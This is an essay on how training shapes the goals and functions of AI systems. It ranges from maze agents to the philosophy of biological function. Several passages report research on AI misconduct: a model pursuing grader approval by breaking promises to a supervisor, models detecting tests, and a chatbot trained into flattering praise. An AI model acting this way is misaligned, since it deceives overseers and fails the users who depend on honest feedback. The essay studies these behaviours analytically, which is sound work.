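More recent experiments show that a system's goals can depend on its whole training, not just the last criterion. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in small mazes. Some agents learned to find one object, and others learned to find one and then another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, testing all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some objects with colours and shapes that no agent had met in training.

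They first asked whether the agents' choices were coherent. To test this, they gave each object a score for each agent, so that the chance of the agent choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the scores:

chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If objects A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose A over B about 73 per cent of the time and A over C about 88 per cent. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since each agent had only ever had one rewarding object to find at a time.

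The agents' preferences usually depended more on shape than on colour. This may not hold for other systems. One of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had learned to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even when the second object shared neither colour nor shape with the first. For example, an agent that learned to find red crosses and then black rings would still tend to value crosses. Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from an agent's training history using only ten changing quantities, although each network had 4.8 million parameters. Language models are also trained in several stages, but they differ so much from these small networks that they may not show the same patterns.

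In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) designed a small language model so that reward would have an unwanted effect. They taught it to answer questions as either of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then raised the model's accuracy on them from 40 to 63 per cent, but its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero.

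The model was still able to answer the questions, but the reward had favoured Alice over Bob, and Alice refused questions labelled B. This is an unusually clear case of selection within a single network, because two ways of behaving actually competed. The researchers built in that competition, so the experiment can't show how often anything similar happens in ordinary training.

### When the criterion becomes the goal

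A system can also pursue its training criterion too closely. Developers may want a model to write good code, but training rewards any code that gets a high score from the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work. A model that has learned about graders might aim for a high score instead of good code. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves the same way as one that aims to write good code.

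Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

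The models were versions saved during a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. More training had made the model's behaviour depend more on what it had learned about the grader's rewards.

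This resembles Dickinson's experiments with rats, in which changing how much a rat wanted the food changed how often it pressed the lever. It is better evidence of a goal than the CoinRun result, because the model's behaviour depended on what it thought would earn the grader's approval. It doesn't show that the model wanted approval for its own sake rather than as a means to something else, or that models behave this way after safety training. Højmark and colleagues also note that models sometimes recognise such choices as tests and answer accordingly. This is partly why they used documents instead of telling the model directly what the grader wanted.

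### Measuring goals from behaviour

Dennett's intentional stance suggests a way to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. If the system is pursuing it, assuming so should help us predict what the system will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a formula. For a single choice among n options, it is:

goal-directedness = average of [log p(action) − log(1/n)]

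Here p(action) is the probability we would give the system's actual choice if we assumed it was pursuing a certain objective. An option's probability is proportional to e^(β × value), where value is how well the option serves the objective and β is how reliably the system picks better options. If β is 0, every option is equally likely. We use whichever β gives the best predictions. The term log(1/n) is what we would get by guessing at random, so the formula measures how much better our predictions are than guessing.

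In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese. If p is the probability given to what the mouse actually does, the average of log p, in natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 yields log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

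The score depends on where we test the mouse. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69, even if it ignores the cheese. If we put the cheese on a random side, the same mouse scores 0. The CoinRun agent was like this mouse, since we couldn't tell from its training levels whether it was pursuing the coin. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because we could predict its movements perfectly from the position of the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

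A system may also score low because it lacks the ability to reach its goal, even if it is pursuing it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by testing each model's abilities separately. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using slightly inaccurate measurements. Suppose choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and a model measures well enough to reach 17 but only reaches 16. It scores 0.5, because it got halfway from the random average to the height it could have reached. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Current models are much more capable and may also use their abilities more fully.

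A newer experiment found that a language model could be distracted from its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. This may be because keys usually matter in the stories and games people write about.

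If we knew that the model's objective was to reach the goal square, we could predict most of its moves in that experiment, but not its detours to the key. Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model and found a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. This kind of evidence can help us tell whether a wrong move came from a mistaken map or from an attraction to something else, which may not be clear from the move alone.

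### The argument from human evolution

Langosco and colleagues explain why a trained system might not aim at its training criterion by comparing it to people. Few people try to have as many descendants as they can, and most pursue substitutes such as food and love. Substitutes can be easier to learn to pursue, because an animal gets feedback on its search for food many times a day but reproduces much less often.

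The argument needs only a difference between what selection favoured and what people pursue. It doesn't require people to have missed a target that selection set, which they haven't, since selection has no goal, as Mayr insisted. The fact that there are now more than eight billion people is also a weak objection. Selection favours those who leave more descendants than others do, and population growth doesn't show that anyone is aiming at that.

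The comparison between training and natural selection is weaker if training is more like learning within a lifetime. To a large extent, people do come to want what their own learning has rewarded. Someone who enjoys chocolate usually wants more of it. On this view, selection is like an engineer who chose the rewards, and people's lack of interest in maximising descendants shows only that those rewards were an imperfect substitute for reproduction. But even on this view, a learner's goals can differ from what its learning rewards. Many people refuse to try heroin because they expect it to be so rewarding that they would want it again.

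Another difference is that people's distant ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so nobody could aim at it and selection couldn't favour doing so. A language model, however, may have read a great deal about graders and rewards, and the later version of o3 seems to have used such knowledge. So language models may be more likely than people to aim at the criterion that shaped them. This answers part of the argument, but it isn't reassuring if the criterion differs from what the developers want.

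Unlike natural selection, engineers can also think of unusual conditions, test a system in them and change its training before anyone uses it. Natural selection couldn't adapt people to contraception before it existed. Randomly placed coins show how effective the engineers' approach can be when they know what to vary. It works less well on a model that pursues the grader's approval, because the model may do well in every condition with a good grader.

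Human evolution is also only one case, and nobody can rerun it under different conditions, so we can't learn from it how often a system's goals will differ from its criterion. Experiments on trained systems are better evidence, and they already show that the frequency depends heavily on the details of training.

### Do language models want anything?

A system can have a goal in the sense used here without having desires or intentions. Whether language models have either depends partly on what desires are. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) considers interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them. Dennett and Davidson helped to develop this view, which doesn't require consciousness and allows even very simple creatures to have desires.

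Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them. The late version of o3 seems to fit this pattern. It broke promises under one set of documents and mostly kept them under the other, which we can explain by saying that it wanted the grader's approval in both cases but had different beliefs about how to get it.

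One experiment with promises is not enough to show that a model has a desire, because a desire should also help to explain what the model does elsewhere. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether attributing beliefs to models helps to explain what they do across situations. It reports that early language models were often too inconsistent for descriptions of their beliefs to be useful, but that highly capable ones are coherent enough for such descriptions to predict their behaviour well. The tests involved single decisions, so they do not show whether the same is true of long tasks. They also measured only how accurate the predictions were, and the paper acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that the models believe anything.

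Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence that language models have desires and intentions is suggestive but inconclusive. They reject the objection that producing text is too limited to count as acting, since a person who could only send messages might still have many desires. The test is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them. In cooperation games, for example, some older models changed their offers after playing the other role. This looks like adjusting a plan but could have simpler causes.

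Others think interpretationism makes desires too easy to have. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems that don't have them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have real intentionality or the kinds of agency people attribute to them. It considers Grindrod's use of Millikan's theory, on which a model's words can be about the world because they perform the functions words have. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that the model intends anything by them.

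A critic of interpretationism might look inside the model for a state that works the way a desire or intention does. An intention to write a certain word should differ from a mere prediction that the word will come next, because the intention should help cause the word and shape the words before it. The philosopher Iwan Williams discusses this distinction in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* The distinction is hard to draw in a language model, because the model uses its predictions to choose what it writes. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* questions whether current tools for examining networks can identify beliefs, desires and intentions.

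If a desire has to be a distinct inner state, the experiment with o3 doesn't establish that the model had one. Its promise-breaking might have come from many separate habits of responding to information about graders, without any internal representation of approval as something to seek. To test this, researchers could look for a single pattern of activity that drives grader-pleasing behaviour in very different tasks, then check whether suppressing it stops that behaviour in all of them while leaving the model's knowledge about graders intact.

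## Can one account based on optimisation explain the norms too?

On the theories that trace functions to history, a part's function is the effect for which some process favoured it. The process may be natural selection, learning from feedback or gradient descent. Since each of these seems to push some quantity up or down, one definition could cover them all:

> A thing has the function of doing F if an optimisation process produced or kept it because doing F improved the quantity that the process optimises.

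The thing itself need not have done F, as long as its predecessors did. The definition might explain norms as well as functions because under it, as under the selected-effects theory, a heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping. A biologist, a neuroscientist and an engineer could then all mean the same thing by "malfunction".

### Five cases

The heart fits the definition if the quantity is success relative to rivals. The population's average fitness won't work, because selection sometimes lowers it, as it did when hawks spread among doves. But the population's average relative success is always 1, so selection can't raise it. We therefore also have to count a process as optimising if it favours whatever scores higher at the time, even when nothing improves overall.

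In *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette objects that evolution has no criterion that exists before the process starts. Bees' colour vision and the colours of the flowers they visit are adapted to each other, so what counted as success kept changing for both. A criterion broad enough to stay fixed, such as survival, applies to every species, so it can't explain why people speak and nematode worms don't. This is a good reason not to picture evolution as heading for an optimum, but it is a weaker objection to the definition, which needs only a fact about what made a difference at the time.

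A chess player learns to look for undefended pieces before every move. The habit lasts because it helps her win, so its function is to find such pieces. If she is tired one evening and overlooks an undefended queen, the habit has failed. The objective here has several sources: the rules define winning, she wants to win, and something in her brain makes winning strengthen the habits that led to it.

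The pneumonia classifier's unit also fits the definition. Training strengthened its connection to the output because its influence lowered the loss. Researchers need separate evidence of that influence, since *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that how selectively a unit responds turned out to be a poor guide to how much the task depends on it. The definition also leaves an old problem unsolved. Detecting the mark and indicating pneumonia both lowered the loss, so either could be F.

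Water flows down the steepest slope nearby, which may not be the shortest way down, but rivers do sometimes shorten their courses. Suppose a river falls 3 metres along a bend 6 kilometres long, and a flood then cuts through the 1-kilometre neck of land between the ends of the bend. The new channel is six times as steep, so the water flows faster and digs it deeper, while the old bend fills with silt. The new channel lasts because it carries water downhill. If a landslide blocks it, the definition seems to imply that the channel has malfunctioned.

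A marble settling in a bowl also reduces a quantity, its height. But rolling isn't why the marble exists, and it would be the same marble if it had stuck to the side.

| Case | Is there an objective? | Did the effect explain the part? | Can it malfunction? | Who or what set the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Yes, reproductive success relative to rivals | Yes, earlier hearts helped by pumping | Yes | Nobody; it depended on how the ancestors lived |
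| Chess habit | Yes, winning | Yes, it won games and so it lasted | Yes | The rules, the player and her brain's response to winning |
| Network's unit | Yes, the loss | Yes, its influence lowered the loss | Yes | The engineers, and whoever labelled the images |
| River channel | Only in the sense that water moves lower | Yes, the flow keeps the channel open | Yes by the definition, though hardly anyone would say so | Nobody; it follows from gravity and the land |
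| Marble in a bowl | Only in the sense that the marble moves lower | No | No | Nobody; it follows from gravity and the bowl |

### Rivers and marbles

It is difficult to exclude these cases by defining "optimisation" more tightly. *Defining optimization*, an introduction for people who study agents, notes that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, and it accepts attractors as optimisers, though boring ones. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system tends towards from a range of starting points. Complexity Explorer's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares that range to the land from which all the surface water drains to the lowest point. If attractors count as optimisers, rivers and marbles are ordinary cases of optimisation.

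The marble is a harder case than it appears in the table, because someone could say that the relevant part is the marble's *position*. In thick syrup, a marble moves at a speed roughly proportional to the slope beneath it, so it follows nearly the same rule as gradient descent. It stays at the bottom because that is the lowest point, just as a parameter stays at 3 because the loss is lowest there. If training gives the parameter a function, it is hard to see why the marble's position shouldn't have one.

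The best reply is that the parameter lowers the loss by changing how one unit affects another, which changes the diagnosis. The marble's position doesn't cause its low height, because being at the bottom is the same thing as being low. So we can exclude the marble by requiring F to be an effect that the part produces. This requirement doesn't exclude the river, since carrying water is an effect that a channel produces.

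We could instead require trial and retention. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) gives three conditions under which a process can build up adaptations, even without a population or reproduction. The system's features vary randomly, some states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. But a river seems to meet these conditions too. Floods and fallen trees alter its course at random, some courses last longer than others, and a slightly altered course is usually about as stable as the old one. Arthur lists neural networks as an example, but training without a random element would seem to fail the first condition.

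Other theories exclude the river by adding a restriction. Garson limits his theory to biology, Shea lists the processes that count, and the organisational account requires a system whose different parts maintain one another. These restrictions may be reasonable, but none follows from the idea of optimisation. A defender of the unified definition could instead accept that river channels have functions. That is consistent, but then optimisation doesn't distinguish things that can fail from things that merely change.

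### Optimisation without the history

In a dialogue on LessWrong, Ramana, Steve and John look for an account of function that doesn't depend on the past. Ramana thinks that evolution explains how hearts came to have functions, but not what it is to have a function. In Ramana's view, a heart that formed by chance in a swamp would have the same function as an ordinary heart, because it would be the same kind of thing.

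John's answer relies on compression, which means finding the shortest description from which one could reconstruct something. Sometimes the shortest description is "whatever scores highest on this objective, within these limits". John suggests that the objective is then the thing's purpose, however the thing came about. For example, one could describe a network trained to play the board game Go by giving its structure and its loss, plus a correction for the randomness in its training, instead of listing all its parameters.

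This works for the marble. A few digits give its position, so mentioning the lowest point barely shortens the description. The river is harder, because its course may have thousands of bends, and "downhill from here" describes them briefly to anyone with a map of the land. But most people already know that water flows downhill, so adding a purpose doesn't shorten their description further. John similarly argues that only an objective beyond the laws of physics should count, since many of those laws already describe some quantity taking its lowest value.

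The drawback is that a thing's purpose depends on what the observer already knows. Steve notes that a being that could calculate everything from physics would not need to describe anything as the product of optimisation. Steve also doubts that the account captures what a thing is *supposed* to do. Suppose someone spends decades collecting pieces of driftwood that fit together into a sphere. John thinks the pile has the function of fitting together, and would have it even if the same pieces had washed up by chance. Steve thinks the pieces are supposed to fit only because somebody intends them to.

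This account might explain malfunction in cases like the patient's stiffened heart valve. The shortest description of the valve may be "a valve that stops backflow, with mineral deposits", so its failure is a departure from an objective that still helps to describe it. But if the disease destroys enough of the valve, the objective will no longer shorten the description. On this account, the valve would then have no function and so could not malfunction, which is an odd result for the most seriously damaged valves. A theory that bases function on the valve's ancestry avoids this result.

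*A Unifying Theory of Biological Function* (van Hateren, 2017) puts the quantity inside the organism. It assumes that every living thing contains a process that estimates how well the organism is likely to survive and reproduce. When the estimate is low, the organism varies its behaviour more. For example, halving the estimate might double the variability. An organism that is doing badly therefore keeps trying new things until something works, without foreseeing what will. In simulations, populations with this mechanism outcompeted populations with constant variability, even when the constant level was the best available.

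On this theory, a trait has a function if and only if X monitors how well it works. A polar bear's fur has the function of keeping heat in even in a tropical zoo, where it does harm, because the bear's X still treats heat loss as bad. A malformed heart keeps its function because X still monitors the circulation. Swampman would have the same X as Davidson, and therefore the same functions. Rivers and marbles have no X, so their traits have no functions.

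If X exists, something in the organism registers when it falls short of a standard and responds, so the standard isn't merely one that biologists apply to it. But van Hateren calls the theory "largely conjectural", and grants that its apparent examples may have other explanations. It is also unclear how much detail X would have to track. Sensors in the arteries respond to blood pressure, not to whether the aortic valve has shut. If the valve has a function because its failure affects the pressure, everything else that affects the pressure might have one too. The theory also doesn't yet cover the network's unit. Van Hateren leaves artefacts for later work, and the pneumonia classifier doesn't track its loss once training has ended.

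### Is there always an objective?

*Defining optimization* also raises the problem that Bredenberg and Savin found with brains. Someone can name an objective to fit whatever a system does. If any such objective counts, the unified definition doesn't exclude much.

Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, asks anyone who claims that a living system maximises something to define the quantity exactly and explain what stops it from growing without limit. Ideally, they should also measure it, compare it with the highest possible value, and derive predictions that independent experiments can test.

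Bialek's classic example is the insect eye, which consists of many small lenses. On a head of radius R, a lens of width d covers an angle of about d/R, so smaller lenses allow a more detailed image. But light spreads out as it passes through a small lens, which blurs the image by an angle of about λ/d, where λ is the wavelength. The best compromise is where the two angles are about equal, which gives:

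d = √(λR)

For green light, with a wavelength of about 0.0005 millimetres, and a head 1 millimetre in radius, the best lens is about 0.022 millimetres wide. A head four times as large should have lenses twice as wide. The physiologist Horace Barlow measured insects in a Cambridge museum and found that lens size rose with the square root of head size. The theory has no adjustable numbers, so Barlow couldn't have made it fit the measurements by changing the objective afterwards.

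Passing this test shows that the lenses are close to the best size for sharp vision, but not that they are that size *because* sharp vision helped. Bialek acknowledges that evolutionary theory rarely settles this question, since nobody knows how to weigh a benefit such as better sight against the energy it requires. The unified definition requires evidence that the objective affected what the process kept. For a trained network, engineers can get such evidence by retraining it with a different loss. An objective invented afterwards can't have affected what the process kept, so the definition excludes it, mainly through the word "because".

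### Loss, reward and what users want

A trained system usually has too many real objectives. Suppose a chatbot praises every essay it is shown. Pre-training favoured praise to the extent that praise tends to follow essays in the training text. Training on people's preferences then favoured it because raters liked it. This kind of training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the pre-trained model, but if praise adds 0.3 to the reward and only 0.1 to the penalty, training will still strengthen it. When a student then uses the chatbot to find out what is wrong with her essay, it praises the essay instead.

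The chatbot's praise succeeds at pleasing raters, which is its function relative to the reward, but it fails relative to what the student wants. If the company offers the chatbot as a tool for improving essays, the chatbot's deployment function matches what the student wants. These functions don't contradict each other, since a cow's udder can also serve more than one end. But "the chatbot is malfunctioning" is incomplete until the speaker specifies the objective, and the unified definition gives no way to rank the objectives. Engineers can rank them by what people need from the chatbot, but that is a judgement about people, not its training.

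The system may also have an objective of its own. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) suggests that it may be a mistake to look for one objective that explains everything an agent learns. He studies objectives that depend on the agent's features, such as how much error it expects in its predictions, and so can change as the agent learns. The designer chooses the rule that produces the objective, but the agent's state helps determine what counts as an improvement.

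### By-products and constraints

Gould and Lewontin illustrated their complaint about adaptations with St Mark's in Venice. Its domes rest on round arches, which leaves tapering triangular spaces called spandrels between the arches. Any dome built this way leaves such spaces, and the artists used them for mosaics that fit so well that the spaces seem designed for them. Bialek treats this as a caution rather than an objection. Far fewer shapes can hold up a dome than can display a mosaic, so the spandrels may be a good solution to the harder problem of supporting the dome.

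The unified definition is compatible with both sides, because an effect counts as a function only if it helped to explain the part. Displaying mosaics doesn't explain the spandrels, and thumping doesn't explain the heart. By-products are therefore not counterexamples to the definition, but they make it harder to apply.

In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who has never seen a lightbulb, notices that it gives off heat and models it as a radiator. The model may give off as much heat as the bulb, but it will miss how the bulb produces it, because the bulb's maker designed it to give light. Elber-Dorozko thinks neuroscientists risk the same mistake when they train a network on a task and treat the result as a model of how the brain performs it. For example, a system optimised only for moving through water would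 probably resemble a fish rather than a human swimmer, whose body also has to walk.

Chess is one of Elber-Dorozko's examples too. Brains didn't evolve for chess, and we don't know how far we can separate learning a skill from everything else the brain does. A player's habit of looking for undefended pieces may get its function from her practice, but it relies on a visual system that has other functions and would have developed without chess.

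Another example is how finely to divide functions. People's ancestors benefited from telling zebras from tigers, but that ability didn't evolve separately from the rest of their vision. A network trained only to tell zebras from tigers might call anything black and white a zebra, including a chessboard. If every distinction that ever helped someone is a function of human vision, the list is endless. If only the general ability counts, we need a reason to stop at that level, and the unified definition doesn't give one.

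Constraints also affect trained networks. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) describes small networks that sort four points into two groups, according to whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A third input also separates the groups, by a distance that the experimenter can vary. When the distance is large, the networks rely on the third input and represent the points with two units. When it is small, they use four units, one for each point. The proposed explanation is that the network ends up with whichever solution it learns faster. Each of the four units may still have the function of helping to sort the points. But the speed of learning explains why there are four units and not two, since either solution could do the sorting.

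### Standards and reasons

Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, asks why lineages that last should count as *successes* and not just as lineages that didn't die out. The psychologist William James complained in 1890 that people who talk in Darwinian terms treat survival as "a sort of actual should-be". James thought that an animal's survival doesn't matter to its organs, and that only a mind, either the animal's or an onlooker's, can make anything useful or harmful. Bauer adds that the norms people follow help to control what they do, while a standard supposedly set by selection seems to play no part in whether a lineage dies out.

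A standard for classifying failures, like the one for a tapeworm's hooks, need not give anyone a reason to act. In the LessWrong dialogue, John makes the same distinction about the coronavirus's spike protein, whose function is to get into cells even though it would be better if the virus died out. Likewise, the chatbot's training gives nobody a reason to preserve its flattery, even if the flattery works as training shaped it to. Reasons to repair hearts and retrain chatbots come from what people and animals need or want.

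A standard of classification may seem too weak to be called a norm. If we sort rocks by roundness, a jagged rock hasn't failed at anything. The standard for hearts is less arbitrary, because pumping also explains why hearts exist. It is also informative, since a doctor who learns that a valve doesn't close knows what other damage to look for.

But all this is equally true of the blocked river channel. Carrying water explains why the channel is there, and people can expect a flood when it is blocked. The difference seems to be that a failing heart is bad for the animal, while a blocked channel isn't bad for the river. Optimisation can't explain this difference, because a process can favour something that doesn't benefit a living thing. In fruit flies, selection favoured the X chromosome that disrupts rival sperm for doing so, even though this harms the fly. An account of norms that includes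 benefit therefore has to say what benefits an organism, as the organisational and goal-contribution accounts try to do.

### Trial and prediction

The unified definition also has to cover two ways of reaching a good result. Raymond Douglas, in *Optimisation*, distinguishes selective processes, which keep what has worked, from predictive ones, which rely on expectations about what will work. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic by selection, while a hacker gets into a secure system by prediction. Many cases, such as dog breeding, mix the two. Douglas warns that people who mistake selection for prediction tend to see intentions that aren't there and to overestimate how well the results will work in new conditions.

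Selection can achieve a great deal without prediction. Arthur discusses an example adapted from the biologist Richard Dawkins, in which a lock has 23 wheels that each show one of 26 letters. At one try per second, finding the right combination by spinning all the wheels each time would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it is right, it takes about ten minutes, even if the wheels have to come right in a fixed order.

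Others draw the line elsewhere. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, contrasts a search program, which can try many options before settling on one, with a heat-seeking missile, which gets only one flight. Douglas classes a chess program that examines thousands of possible moves as predictive, while Demski classes it as a controller that uses selection internally, because it compares the moves before playing one. Demski is unsure whether the distinction separates two kinds of system or only two ways of analysing them. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* distinguishes searching in the world from searching in a model of it, but notes that both steer part of the world into a smaller set of states.

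That is a good reason to count them as one kind if we are asking how strongly a process pushes towards a result, but a weaker one if we are asking what gives a thing its function. According to Bauer, the philosopher Philip Kitcher thought Darwin had shown that there can be design without a designer, while Paul Davies replied that no single concept of design covers both artefacts and the products of natural selection. The unified definition has trouble covering both. When an engineer designs a new kind of valve on a computer, the first one exists because the engineer expected it to stop backflow, not because any such valve has ever done so.

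We could change the definition to include effects that a process *predicted* would improve the quantity, but that would bring back the foresight the definition was supposed to do without. It would also include effects that never occur, because predictions can be wrong. In 1903 the American inventor Samuel Langley built an apparatus to launch his aeroplane, the Aerodrome. As Bauer points out, it didn't give the plane the lift it needed, and by the laws of physics it couldn't have. Its function was still to launch the plane, because Langley built it for that. Selection can't give a part a function like that, since it can favour only effects that have occurred.

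Gradient descent is an awkward case. It doesn't choose among rival networks, but one reader of Douglas's post argued that it in effect selects among all the small steps available. Each step also relies on a sort of prediction about how a change would affect the loss. But this prediction covers only one small step and doesn't represent what any part of the network will end up doing. The calculations that strengthened the mark unit's connection contained nothing like Langley's plan for a launcher.
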